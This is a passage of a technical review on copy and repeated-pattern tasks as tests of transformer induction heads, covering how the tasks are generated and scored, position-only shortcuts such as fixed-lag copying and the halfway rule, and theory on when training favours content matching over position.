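# Copy and repetition tasks as tests of transformer mechanisms, and the positional shortcuts they allow

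## How repeated-pattern tasks are built and what they are meant to test

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A repeated-pattern task applies this next-token prediction to artificial sequences in which a random block of tokens, the motif, occurs and later repeats. The model can't predict the motif when it first occurs, but it can predict nearly every token of the repeat if it finds the first occurrence and copies what followed. The task therefore looks like a clean test of whether the model does this.

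Repeated-pattern tasks come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed very small transformers and found two components that work together to continue repeated text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then used repeated random tokens to define one of those components, the induction head, and look for it in models with billions of parameters.

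### Attention heads and position encodings

Each position in the sequence has a vector that starts as a code for the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For the current position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and all earlier ones, and it "attends" to the positions with large weights. It then takes information from those positions in proportion to their weights and adds it to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two steps are separable, because different matrices control them. A head copies when the information it moves raises the probability of the token it attended to, so a head can be good at copying even if it attends to the wrong position.

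An attention head computes its weights by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can attend to. If those vectors held only token identities, the head could compare tokens but not their positions. A position encoding supplies the missing information. In the sequence *fox cup red ink fox cup red ink*, a model that has read as far as the second *cup*, in slot 6, should predict *red*, which last appeared in slot 3. An absolute encoding attaches one code to slot 3 and another to slot 6. A relative encoding, such as the rotary scheme known as RoPE, makes the attention score depend on the distance between the slots, which is three. Adding a word at the front changes the absolute codes to those of slots 4 and 7 but leaves the distance at three.

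A head that always attends a fixed number of positions back is easy to build with a relative positional encoding, and possible with an absolute one. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the absolute encoding consists of sine waves, shifting by a fixed number of positions is a rotation, which the head's weights can learn. In their one-layer models, they found a few primarily positional heads, including one that attended to either the current token or the previous one.

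### The circuit the task is after

Suppose the text so far is "... A B ... A" and the correct next token is B. In the two-layer network that Elhage and colleagues reverse engineered, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one place back from every position and adds the identity of the token there to the current position's vector. The vector at B therefore encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. In the second layer, an induction head's query at the later A matches any position whose preceding token was A. The head therefore attends to B and copies B's identity into the current position, which makes B more probable as the next token. Where no earlier A exists, the induction heads in that network attend to a special start token and contribute nothing.

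Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe the same circuit as two matching conditions. The previous-token head at position *i* attends to the position whose position code is that of *i* − 1, whatever token is there. The induction head at position *k* attends to the position *i* whose stored previous token equals the token at *k*, however far back that is. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each suffice for the basic task. In the proof's construction, the first layer likewise needs no comparison of tokens, and the second needs no position encoding. Content matching, meaning choosing where to copy from by comparing tokens, happens entirely in the second layer.

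Trained networks come close to this picture, though the previous-token head fits it better than the induction head. In a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and compared the damage with that from removing the head. For the first-layer head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the difference in loss (the penalty for wrong predictions). For the induction head, attending to the start token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent, and also allowing two-token matches raised this to about 75 per cent.

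One ordinary attention layer cannot run this circuit, because a head scores each position using only the token there and the current token, while the circuit needs a score that depends on the token *before* the one attended to. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer that solves the task must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that suffices. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key blended in the key of the position before it, one-layer models began to predict late tokens in a text much better than early ones, which plain one-layer models hardly do. This is consistent with the shift by one place being what plain one-layer models lack.

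Two layers can also produce the same behaviour in another way. A first-layer head finds the earlier A by comparing tokens and copies its *position* into the later A. The second-layer head then attends to the position just after the copied one. Olsson and colleagues report signs of this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It needs position codes in the running vectors, where a head can copy them, so rotary models cannot use it. The mechanism still matches content, because the token comparison determines where the second head attends. A model's reliance on position codes is therefore not by itself evidence against induction.

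### The usual generator

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the task as a rule: if the current symbol is A and B followed the previous occurrence of A, predict B. The rule doesn't specify how far apart the two As are. A short procedure usually generates the sequences used to train or test a network.

1. Choose a vocabulary and a motif length P.
2. Draw P tokens at random from the vocabulary. This is the motif.
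3. Write the motif out, then write it out again directly afterwards, as many times as needed. Many versions put a start token at the front.
4. Have the model predict the next token throughout, but score only its predictions inside the second and later copies.

P is then also the period, the number of positions between a token and its next occurrence in the following copy. For *fox cup red ink* it is 4. If a designer puts filler between the copies, the period becomes longer than the motif. Because the recipe puts no filler at the front, it also implicitly fixes the start position, so the first copy begins at the same place in every sequence.

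Step 4 is needed because the first copy consists of random draws, which no model can predict better than chance. When the model predicts the first token of the second copy, the current token is the last token of the first copy. That token usually has not occurred before, so content matching has no earlier occurrence to use. A test of content matching should therefore start scoring at the second token of the second copy.

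Repeated-pattern tasks use random tokens so that a model can't solve them from memory, the way a model trained on English can finish a stock phrase without using the context. Olsson and colleagues give a subtler reason: a head might copy from the context by attending to any earlier word that could plausibly come next, without finding what followed the current word last time. Neither strategy works on random tokens, because no token is more plausible than another. Elhage and colleagues thought a random repeated sequence was probably "the hardest test one can give" induction heads. The induction heads in their two-layer model passed it on a sequence repeated three times, although the model had been trained on ordinary text.

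Matching is harder when a token can occur more than once in the repeated pattern. Ji-An and colleagues avoided such repeats by shuffling 100 common English tokens and presenting the shuffled list twice after a single marker token, for a prompt of 201 tokens. Every token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence, and so one possible continuation. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) uses sequences of 128 tokens with 10 distinct tokens and five-token repeating patterns. If one draws five tokens independently from ten, about 70 per cent of the patterns will contain some token twice, and a match on the current token alone can then point to two different continuations. To choose between them, the model has to match on at least the last two tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) treats this as a family of tasks, in which a *k*th-order induction head conditions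 its prediction on the last *k* tokens. A model that makes errors on a small-vocabulary version may have a working first-order head and lack only the ability to match longer sequences.

### From behaviour to a score for each head

Accuracy measures the whole model, so researchers look at attention directly to find which head is responsible. A common reference is the definition by Olsson and colleagues, who call a head an induction head if it has two properties on a repeated random sequence. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit (the raw score before conversion into a probability) of the token it attends to.

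To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, then repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. They averaged the relevant attention weights over 10 such examples. They measured copying separately, on a single unrepeated run of 25 random tokens, as the share of the head's total increase in the logits that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A head can score high on prefix matching and low on copying. In a 40-layer model, a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while a head that helped with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further before it becomes a prediction. They also say the scores form a continuum, so any cut-off between induction heads and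 other heads involves a choice.

For back-to-back repeats the prefix-matching measurement reduces to a simple formula, the induction score. Let the first copy of the motif fill slots 1 to P, let there be *n* copies in all, and write *a*(*t*, *s*) for the weight with which the head attends from slot *t* to slot *s*. Then

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{(n-1)P}\sum_{t=P+1}^{nP} a(t,\; t-P+1).$$

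The current token last appeared at position *t* − P, and the token that followed it is at *t* − P + 1. The lag, or the number of places between the current token and the one the head attends to, is therefore P − 1. In the *fox cup red ink* example, the formula selects the attention weight from slot 6 to slot 3. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long sequence scores close to 0. The formula identifies the target only by distance, so it can produce false positives.

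Published scores do not all follow this formula, so comparing them takes care. Olsson and colleagues include the matching tokens in all earlier repeats, whereas the formula above counts only the nearest. Ji-An and colleagues define the target by content, as any earlier position whose preceding token equals the current token, and divide the attention on such targets by *all* the attention the head pays. Tokens in the first copy have no earlier match, but their attention still counts in the denominator. Read literally, this definition would give even a perfect head a score of only about 0.5 on their 201-token prompt. Their clearest example, head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, attends mostly to the start token during the first copy and switches to the expected positions in the second, which appears as a diagonal stripe on a plot of attention weights.

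### Three designs that share a name

"Copying task" and "induction task" can refer to quite different data. The recipe above produces back-to-back repeats, in which one sequence yields many scored predictions. If P is constant, the answer to each prediction is the same distance back in the sequence.

A marker-divided copy task presents a string, a special marker token, and then the string again, as in *fox cup red ink | fox cup red ink*. The model reads up to the marker and has to reproduce what came before it. The marker takes up one position, so the period is the length of the string plus one. A matching head alone cannot produce the *fox* that follows the marker, because the current token is the marker, which has not occurred before. The model needs another way to find the start of the string, perhaps a start token or an absolute position code. From *fox* onwards, the induction circuit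 works as usual.

A single-query task replaces the long repeat with a list of pairs followed by a query about one of them, as in *fox 3 cup 8 red 5 cup*, where the answer is *8*. The model makes one scored prediction per sequence, and the designer can put the relevant pair anywhere in the list. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, describe a well-known version in which each pair is a handwritten character and its label, and the query is another character. Aditya Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on this version in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Accuracy reached 99.99 per cent after a sudden drop in the loss, which coincided with the formation of induction circuits. To check that the first-layer heads were not producing the answers themselves, they cut those heads' direct route to the output and left the second layer's activations intact. Accuracy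 fell only to 99.98 per cent. Earlier in training the first-layer heads had contributed directly, so a model can begin with one method and finish with another on the same task.

### What a high score is supposed to show

If a small transformer trained on back-to-back repeats of random tokens predicts the later copies almost without error, the answers must have come from the context, because nothing stored in the weights could have supplied them. Whether the model found them by comparing tokens needs separate evidence, since a fixed period also allows a rule that involves no matching. The designer would like to infer that the model found the earlier occurrence of the current token and copied its successor. The known way to do that in a small transformer is the two-head circuit, so the model has presumably learned it and should also handle motifs, periods and start positions that never occurred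 in training. Olsson and colleagues make a cautious version of this claim about generalization. They write that the rule applies whatever A and B are, and that induction heads can therefore "in some sense work *out of distribution*".

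## Position-only rules that solve a fixed-period task

Suppose a motif of four tokens, K D W R, is written twice, so the period P is 4. After K D W R K D, the correct next token is W. A model can find it by content matching, which means matching the current D to the earlier D in slot 2 and copying the W that followed it. It can also look three places back from slot 6 and copy the W in slot 3. The same offset works at the neighbouring positions, leading from the K in slot 5 to the D in slot 2, and from the W in slot 7 to the R in slot 4. This second rule chooses the slot by position alone, without using the tokens' identities.

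The algebra behind this takes one line. Write *x*(*t*) for the token in slot *t*. In a pattern that repeats with period P, every token after the first copy equals the token P places before it, so

$$x(t+1) = x(t+1-P) = x\big(t-(P-1)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the token P − 1 places behind the current one. Copying that token is the fixed-lag rule, which never uses the identity of the current token. The equation holds for every motif, so testing a model on motifs it never saw in training rules out memorisation but not the fixed-lag rule, which still scores 100 per cent.

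On such data the fixed-lag rule can do better than matching. After K D W R, it correctly gives K, while matching has no earlier R to use. The rule also handles motifs in which a token occurs twice. In K D K R K D K the next token is R, which the rule copies from three places back. Matching on the current token alone can go wrong here because the nearest earlier K is followed by D.

Suppose the motif is one token longer, K D W R M. After K D W R M K D, content matching still finds the D in slot 2 and predicts W. A model that learned "three places back" on the shorter motifs copies slot 4 instead and predicts R. Its prediction is one token too far along the motif at every scored position, so it is always wrong if the five tokens are all different. The two methods agree at every scored position in the P = 4 data and at none in the P = 5 data.

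### Four rules and the designs that allow them

The fixed-lag rule is the simplest of several rules that use position to choose where to copy from. Which rules work depends on what the task's designer held constant.

| Rule | Slot it copies from when the current slot is *t* | Design on which it is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | *t* − (P − 1) | Repeats with the same period in every sequence |
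| Absolute table | The slot listed for *t* | Any design in which the current slot determines the answer's slot |
| Halfway | (*t* + 1)/2 | A single query, with equal gaps before and after the first pair |
| Counting from a marker in slot *m* | *t* − *m* + 1 | A string that starts in slot 1, then a marker, then the string again |

An absolute table is a list of instructions such as "from slot 6, copy slot 3". For back-to-back repeats with a constant period, it is the fixed-lag rule written out slot by slot, so the two give the same answers on every slot that training covered. On longer sequences, the table has no entries for the new slots, while a rule about distances could still apply. The table is also more flexible, because each entry can use a different lag. If a designer always puts one query in slot 20 with its answer in slot 7, and a second query in slot 30 with its answer in slot 25,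 a table can handle both with two entries, though no single lag fits them.

With the halfway rule, a model can find the answer from position alone even when the period varies. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a single-query task in which each sequence consists of ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token and its output, another ℓ irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. The model has to supply the output. The second trigger is in slot 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is in slot ℓ + 2, the middle of the sequence. With ℓ = 2, a sequence might be R M D W K F D, where the query is in slot 7 and the answer W is in slot 4. With ℓ = 3, the query moves to slot 9 and the answer to slot 5. The lag grows from three to four, so a fixed-lag rule fails when the two lengths are mixed, but copying the middle token works for both.

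That happens because the first gap and the second gap grow together. If two irrelevant tokens come before the pair and four come after it, the query is again in slot 9, but the answer is in slot 4, and the halfway rule points to the irrelevant token in slot 5. A model can follow the rule without doing division. Kawata and colleagues give their model a separate code for each slot, so it can store the halfway rule as a table of absolute positions, with one entry per sequence length.

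A model can solve the marker-divided copy task by counting from the marker. In *fox cup red ink | fox cup*, the current token is two places after the marker, so the next token is the third in the string, *red*. This rule works for strings of any length because the marker shows where the string ends. The model has to recognise the marker, but it doesn't have to compare the words in the string with each other.

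This rule requires a more complex mechanism than a fixed lag. A head that looks back a set number of places works only if all the strings have the same length, because the distance back to the answer varies with string length. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant position encoding, such as RoPE, can copy all strings of zeros and ones up to length five. Transformers with several layers can express the position-based algorithm, and the paper attributes their failure to use it to training. A model therefore may not learn a positional rule even when its architecture can express it.

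Counting from a marker is also a legitimate way to solve a copy task rather than a shortcut. Copying a string means putting its third token third, whatever the tokens are, so the rule is correct by the definition of the task. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) notes that when tokens repeat within the string, matching content may not identify which occurrence to copy next, so positional information has to help. A high score on marker-divided copying may therefore reflect a general ability to copy, but it isn't evidence of an induction circuit.

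### Finding the period first

A model could also infer the period from the sequence. After K D W R M K, the second K matches the first, five places earlier, which suggests that P is 5. The model can then copy from four places back without comparing any more tokens. Unlike the rules in the table, this method depends on content, but it uses content only to choose a distance, not to find each token's earlier occurrence. It would still work when P changes from 4 to 5, where a fixed lag of three fails.

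D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained transformers on a task that requires something very similar. In their sequences, the probabilities for each token depend only on the token *k* places before it. The value of *k* is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it. Their *k* counts back from the token to be predicted, so it corresponds to P here, and the lag from the current token is *k* − 1. If each token equalled the one *k* places before it, the sequences would be repeated patterns with period *k*.

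D'Angelo and colleagues built a three-layer attention-only transformer that solves this task. The first layer computes, for each candidate *k*, how well the token *k* places back accounts for the token at each position. The second averages those results over the sequence, and the third attends to the position given by the best-scoring *k* and copies from there. Trained three-layer models had attention patterns similar to those of the construction, and two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task. Exact repetition is easier than random transitions, so it may not require three layers. Still, the result makes it plausible that trained transformers infer the period when they process repeated patterns.

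Changing one token can show whether a model infers the period or matches tokens. Replacing the second D in K D W R M K D with a W gives K D W R M K W. A model that matches on the current token finds the earlier W and predicts R, the token that followed it. A model that has inferred P = 5 looks four places back from slot 7, to slot 3, and predicts W. On unaltered sequences, the two methods agree for any period if the motif's tokens are all different.

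### How one head can attend at a fixed distance

These shortcuts matter largely because transformers can easily look a fixed distance back. With RoPE, a single head can do this exactly as the fixed-lag rule requires, regardless of the tokens. RoPE treats the coordinates of a query or key vector as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the slot number. The attention score comes from the dot product of the rotated query and key. Rotating both by the same extra angle leaves that product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the slots.

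Normally the score also depends on the tokens, because the query and key do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, remove that dependence. They give every token's vector one coordinate with the same constant value, and let the head build its queries and keys from that coordinate alone. The fastest RoPE pair turns by one radian per slot. To make the head look *i* places back, they turn the query back by *i* radians beforehand, and the score from slot *t* to slot *s* becomes

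$$A(t,s) = \beta\cos(t-s-i),$$

where β is a positive number that the weights set. The score reaches its maximum, β, when *s* is exactly *i* places behind *t*. At any other slot the quantity in brackets is a whole number other than zero. No such number is a multiple of 2π, so the cosine is below 1 and the score is lower.

The lemma also bounds the total attention weight on the wrong positions. For a context of at most *N* tokens, let Δ be the smallest value of 1 − cos *u* over the whole numbers *u* from 1 to *N*. The bound is *N*·exp(−βΔ), which a large enough β makes arbitrarily small. For the K D W R task, *i* is 3. If the head then passes on the identity of the token it attends to, the model needs no other mechanism to solve the task.

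The construction proves that such a head exists, but a trained head would probably not use only one pair of coordinates. With one pair, the token 47 places back gets nearly the same score as the one three places back, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. In a context of 128 tokens, β must be about 60,000 for the bound to guarantee 99 per cent of the attention on the right token. A second pair largely removes the problem by making the two positions easy to tell apart. In a head with 64 coordinates, the next pair turns by about 0.75 radians per slot, so after 44 slots it is a quarter-turn out of line.

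*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes RoPE attention peak at that distance. It also proves that a head with no position encoding cannot learn to attend always to the current token or always to the previous one. The paper shows two purely positional heads in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. One attends to the current token (a lag of zero) and the other to the previous token (a lag of one). These examples show that training produces such heads at those short lags, but not that it produces them at a lag of 30.

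Chen and colleagues have some evidence about longer lags. They trained transformers on linear recurrences, in which each number is a weighted sum of the preceding *k* numbers, taken modulo a prime. A repeated pattern with period P is the special case where the number P places back has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Some recurrences have an equivalent form that uses fewer numbers but reaches further back. For instance, if each number is the sum of the last three, it is also twice the last number minus the one four places back. When the equivalent form became usable early in the sequence, the models readily learned it but had difficulty learning the original rule, which they needed for the first few predictions. The task required arithmetic as well as copying, but the models learned to use values at fixed distances and tended to learn the rule that used fewer of them.

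Copying from a fixed lag needs only one attention head in one layer, whereas the induction circuit needs two layers. So if a small, ordinary one-layer transformer gets a perfect score on a fixed-period task, a positional rule is by far the most likely explanation.

### Scoring the fixed-lag rule without a model

A designer can check whether the fixed-lag rule solves a dataset before training anything, by coding the rule in a few lines and scoring it. Interpretability researchers call such a hand-written rule an oracle. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) ran this check on their own repeated-pattern task. The paper is a preprint from the chip company Qualcomm that promotes the company's own modification of attention, but only the check is relevant here. Qualcomm's commercial interest is less of a worry for the check than for the paper's claims about its architecture,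 because the check involves no trained network and simple arithmetic comes close to its main result.

Their sequences are 128 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 128. Each contains a motif that starts at a random place and occurs twice. In the training version, they drew each sequence's motif length at random from 24 to 48. They scored only predictions of tokens in the second copy that the first copy determines.

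| Rule | Period fixed | Period drawn from 24 to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed lag | 1.000 | 0.065 |
| Uniform guess | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |

The 1.000 follows from the algebra above. The 0.065 is less obvious, since it is about eight times the rate for guessing. There are 25 possible periods, with an average of 36, and a motif of length P supplies about P scored positions. A large sample therefore contains 48 positions from motifs of length 48 for every 900 positions overall. A rule that always assumes P = 48 gets those 48 right. On the other 852 it copies what is in effect a random token, which is correct one time in 128. Its expected accuracy is

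$$\frac{48}{900} + \frac{852}{900}\cdot\frac{1}{128} \approx 0.053 + 0.007 \approx 0.06.$$

The best rule assumes the longest period, because the longest motifs contribute the most positions. A rule that assumed P = 24 would get only about 0.034. The measured 0.065 is slightly above the estimate for the longest period, perhaps because picking the best lag after seeing the scores favours one that happened to do well on that sample.

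Maitra and colleagues report that no single fixed lag solves the randomised task, but that fixed lags still score above chance. A score of 6 per cent on this task is therefore no evidence of matching, even though it is well above chance.

They also scored a rule that receives each sequence's true period, and it got 1.000 on the randomised data. As they point out, this rule is not a content matcher, because it is given the hidden period. Drawing the period at random removes the single fixed lag, but a model able to infer the period could still solve the task perfectly by counting.

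Content matching may not reach 1.000 on the same data, because Maitra and colleagues drew the motif's tokens with replacement, so a token can occur more than once in a motif. They describe matching as "occasionally ambiguous". Ambiguity is fairly common when matching on the current token alone, since the chance that a given token in a 36-token motif also occurs elsewhere in it is 1 − (127/128)³⁵, or about 24 per cent. Matching on the last two tokens reduces this chance to roughly 0.2 per cent.

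### The same flaw in an older benchmark

Researchers working on recurrent networks met this problem years earlier. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps what it needs in a hidden state of fixed size. The copying task, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, is a standard test of this memory. The network reads a few symbols, such as 14221, the example in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (2019), followed by a long run of blanks and a marker. It has to output blanks until the marker arrives and then reproduce the symbols. The run of blanks has the same length in every sequence, so the network has to output each symbol a fixed number of steps after reading it.

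Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016), in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, worked out by hand how a network could exploit this. At every step, their network rotates pairs of coordinates in its hidden state, each pair at its own rate. They chose the rates so that all the pairs return to their starting angles together after exactly the required delay. In between, the rotations scramble the stored symbols, and each symbol realigns when the network has to output it. They call the rotation matrix a "clock". Like the RoPE head, it works because a set of rotations can line up at one chosen distance and at no other nearby distance.

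They then moved the marker to a random place in each sequence. A network with linear updates that started from random rotations had solved the original task almost immediately. None of the networks with linear updates beat the chance baseline on the variable version, even with a maximum delay of only 100 steps. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets, learned the variable task slowly. Henaff and colleagues concluded that a small choice in designing an artificial test can give one kind of model an advantage that disappears on other tasks.

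For this reason, Gu and Dao (2023) changed the benchmark in *Mamba*. They were comparing their new architecture with models that treat every time step identically, whatever the input. One such model is a global convolution, which computes each output as a weighted sum of earlier inputs, with one weight for each distance back. With a weight of 1 at the right distance and 0 everywhere else, the convolution is the fixed-lag rule. Gu and Dao argue that the original copying task requires only awareness of time, and cite earlier work in which global convolutions solved it.

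Gu and Dao's replacement task, selective copying, puts random spacing between the symbols to be remembered, so the distance between a symbol and its place in the output varies. Other researchers had introduced the same idea in 2019 as the denoising task. A model built on S4, an earlier layer that applies the same update at every step, reached 18.3 per cent accuracy on selective copying. When Gu and Dao let the layer's update depend on the current input and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 97.0 per cent, and the full Mamba model reached 99.8 per cent. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the original task as one of two canonical tests of long-range memory.

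Selective copying is a precedent for varying the spacing, but it doesn't test content matching, because a model can tell the symbols it should remember from the filler by looking at each token on its own. Gu and Dao used a separate induction task to test whether a model could find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

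## Theory of when training selects position and when it selects content

When a positional rule and content matching both get every training example right, gradient descent determines which one the model learns. For the single-query task that the halfway rule solves, Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the mix of sequence lengths in the training data, even though the halfway rule is correct for every length in the mix.

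### The task, the model and the training

Each sequence in this task consists of ℓ random filler tokens, a trigger, its output, another ℓ random filler tokens, and the same trigger again. The model then has to predict the output. The trigger comes from a small set of N_trg special tokens, and no other trigger appears in the sequence. The output and the filler come from the rest of the vocabulary. The gap length ℓ can differ between sequences, and *q*(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ.

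The second trigger is in slot 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is in slot ℓ + 2, so the halfway rule is right for every gap length. Mixing more lengths therefore changes what the model learns even though the shortcut still fits the training data perfectly.

A model counts as generalising out of distribution only if it gives the right output for every pair of gaps, equal or unequal, that fits within its maximum sequence length. Matching meets this requirement, but the halfway rule does not.

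The model has one layer with one attention head. An ordinary layer of this kind cannot run the induction circuit, so Kawata and colleagues build the first half into the input. Each position's vector contains separate codes for the position, its token, and the previous token. The head can then find matches by comparing the current token with the previous-token codes. Training sets the attention matrix, which determines how strongly the head attends to each position, and the value matrix, which turns what the head collects into a prediction.

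Kawata and colleagues start both matrices at zero, then take one large training step on the value matrix, followed by one on the attention matrix. Real training takes thousands of small steps, but theorists often make this simplification because it lets them calculate the trained weights by hand.

### What the two steps produce

With the attention matrix at zero, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sequence. The answer is the only non-trigger token certain to appear in it, since the others occur by chance. The first step therefore sets the value matrix to raise the probability of whatever tokens the head attends to, so at this point the model copies indiscriminately from the whole sequence.

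The second step raises the attention scores of positions that would improve the copied prediction. In a sequence with gap length ℓ, the best position is slot ℓ + 2. The head can recognise it either by its slot code or by the trigger in its previous-token code. The current position also has two identifying features, namely its own slot, 2ℓ + 3, and the trigger it contains. The step links each feature of the current position to each feature of the target, which makes four links. Two of them matter most:

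- A positional link runs from slot 2ℓ + 3 to slot ℓ + 2. This is one entry in the table for the halfway rule.
- A matching link runs from a trigger to any position whose previous token was that trigger. This is what an induction head does.

(The step also creates a positional link to slot ℓ + 3, because the previous-token code there contains the answer too.)

When the training data mix several gap lengths, every length has its own positional link. A sequence with a gap of 3 strengthens the link from slot 9 to slot 5 and does nothing for the link from slot 11 to slot 6, which only sequences with a gap of 4 strengthen. Yet both kinds of sequence strengthen the same matching link if they contain the same trigger. The contributions to matching therefore add up across lengths, while the contributions to position stay separate. Up to a common factor, the strengths after training are

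$$\text{position, at gap } \ell:\ \frac{q(\ell)}{2\ell+3} \qquad\qquad \text{matching:}\ \frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_{k}\frac{q(k)}{2k+3}.$$

The denominators are the sequence lengths. They appear because evenly spread attention gives each position in a longer sequence a smaller share, so a longer sequence changes the weights less.

Matching is harder to learn with more triggers because of the factor 1/N_trg. Each trigger has its own matching link, which gets stronger only on sequences that contain that trigger, while a positional link gets stronger whichever trigger the sequence contains. Adding triggers therefore spreads the training signal for matching over more links, just as adding lengths does for position.

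Suppose there are two triggers and every training sequence has a gap of 3. The positional link from slot 9 to slot 5 has strength 1/9, and each matching link has half that, 1/18. The trained model is then given K A W D R M F G A, where A is the trigger. The gaps are now 1 and 5, so the sequence still has nine tokens, but the correct answer is W in slot 3. The positional link is stronger than the matching link, and because the steps are so large, the position with the highest score gets nearly all the attention. The model therefore attends to slot 5 and outputs R.

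If the training gaps instead range from 3 to 8 with equal probability, the link from slot 9 to slot 5 falls to about 0.019. The matching link falls only to about 0.038, so it is twice as strong and the model outputs W. This comparison omits two smaller links, which do not change either result. Kawata and colleagues trained models on these two datasets, with two triggers and a vocabulary of 16, and plotted the attention matrices. With a single gap length, the strongest component linked slot 9 to slot 5, and the matching component was weaker. With six gap lengths, the plot showed a separate faint link for each length, and the matching component dominated.

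### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues condense the comparison into one number, the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_{\ell}\; q(\ell)/\ell}{\sum_{\ell} q(\ell)/\ell}.$$

The numerator measures the strongest positional link, and the denominator measures what matching accumulates over all lengths, so a high R means that one length dominates. The formula uses ℓ in place of 2ℓ + 3, which makes little difference when the gaps are long.

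| Gap lengths in training, all equally likely | R |
|---|---|
| One length only | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |
| 3 to 15 | 0.18 |

The ranges 3 to 8 and 10 to 15 both contain six gap lengths, but the second has a lower R. In the first range, 1/3 is much larger than 1/8, so the shortest gap contributes far more than the longest. In the second, 1/10 and 1/15 are closer together, so the contributions are more even. R for the six lengths from 10 to 15 is nearly as low as for all thirteen from 3 to 15.

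According to the main theorem, the trained model gets every pair of gaps right if R is below a lower threshold and fails on some test sequences if R is above an upper threshold. Both thresholds are of order 1/N_trg, and the theorem does not cover values of R between them. Kawata and colleagues cite an earlier study of this kind of switch, a 2024 analysis by Hugo Cui and colleagues of a phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model of attention.

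"Of order 1/N_trg" describes how the thresholds scale, not their exact values. Comparing the two strengths above suggests that matching wins when R is below about 1/N_trg, which would be 0.5 for two triggers. But if one follows the proof's constants through, ignoring the small error terms, it guarantees success with two triggers only for R below about 0.02, and its failure result is vacuous below about 40 triggers. The proof also assumes gaps of at least 4 and a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length. It establishes the direction and the scaling, but experiments are needed to show where the switch occurs in a small task with a few triggers.

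### The cheapest training data that favours matching

Longer gaps lower R, but they also make training require more computation, because attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. With equally likely gaps from 1 to K, R is 1/(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K), which falls very slowly as K increases. To bring R down to 1/4, the target for four triggers, K must be at least 31. For ten triggers, it must exceed 12,000. Raising the minimum gap is far more efficient. For four triggers, equally likely gaps from 4 to 10 are enough.

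Kawata and colleagues then asked which distribution meets the target at the lowest average cost, using ℓ² as the cost of a sequence. Their Proposition 8 gives the answer. Use only gaps from 1 to N_trg, and make each gap's probability proportional to its length. With four triggers the probabilities are

$$q(1)=0.1,\quad q(2)=0.2,\quad q(3)=0.3,\quad q(4)=0.4.$$

Here *q*(ℓ)/ℓ is 0.1 for every length, so each length supplies a quarter of the sum and R is 1/4. This takes at least four lengths, because with fewer, at least one would supply more than a quarter. The average of ℓ² is 10, compared with 53 for equally likely gaps from 4 to 10 and 336 for equally likely gaps from 1 to 31.

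These probabilities aren't suitable for direct use. The calculation treats 1/N_trg as the exact threshold and uses gaps below 4, which the main proof excludes. It also replaces 2ℓ + 3 with ℓ, which matters at such short gaps. With the actual sequence lengths, the ratio is about 0.31, above the target of 0.25. The optimum also doesn't account for how many sequences training needs. In the finite-data version of the theorem, the number required for the attention step grows in proportion to the number of gap lengths when they are equally likely. The calculation still supports a general guideline of giving longer gaps more weight, so that the short ones don't dominate the positional signal.

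### Experiments on the halfway rule

Kawata and colleagues first tested the theory on the one-layer model, with the same two-step training. They used all 78 pairs of minimum and maximum gap lengths between 3 and 15, and drew the gap uniformly from each range. They trained each model on 8,192 sequences, then tested it on 1,024 sequences after moving the trigger-output pair to make the gaps unequal. The total length always matched one from the training range, so the test isolates the effect of unequal gaps from that of excess length.

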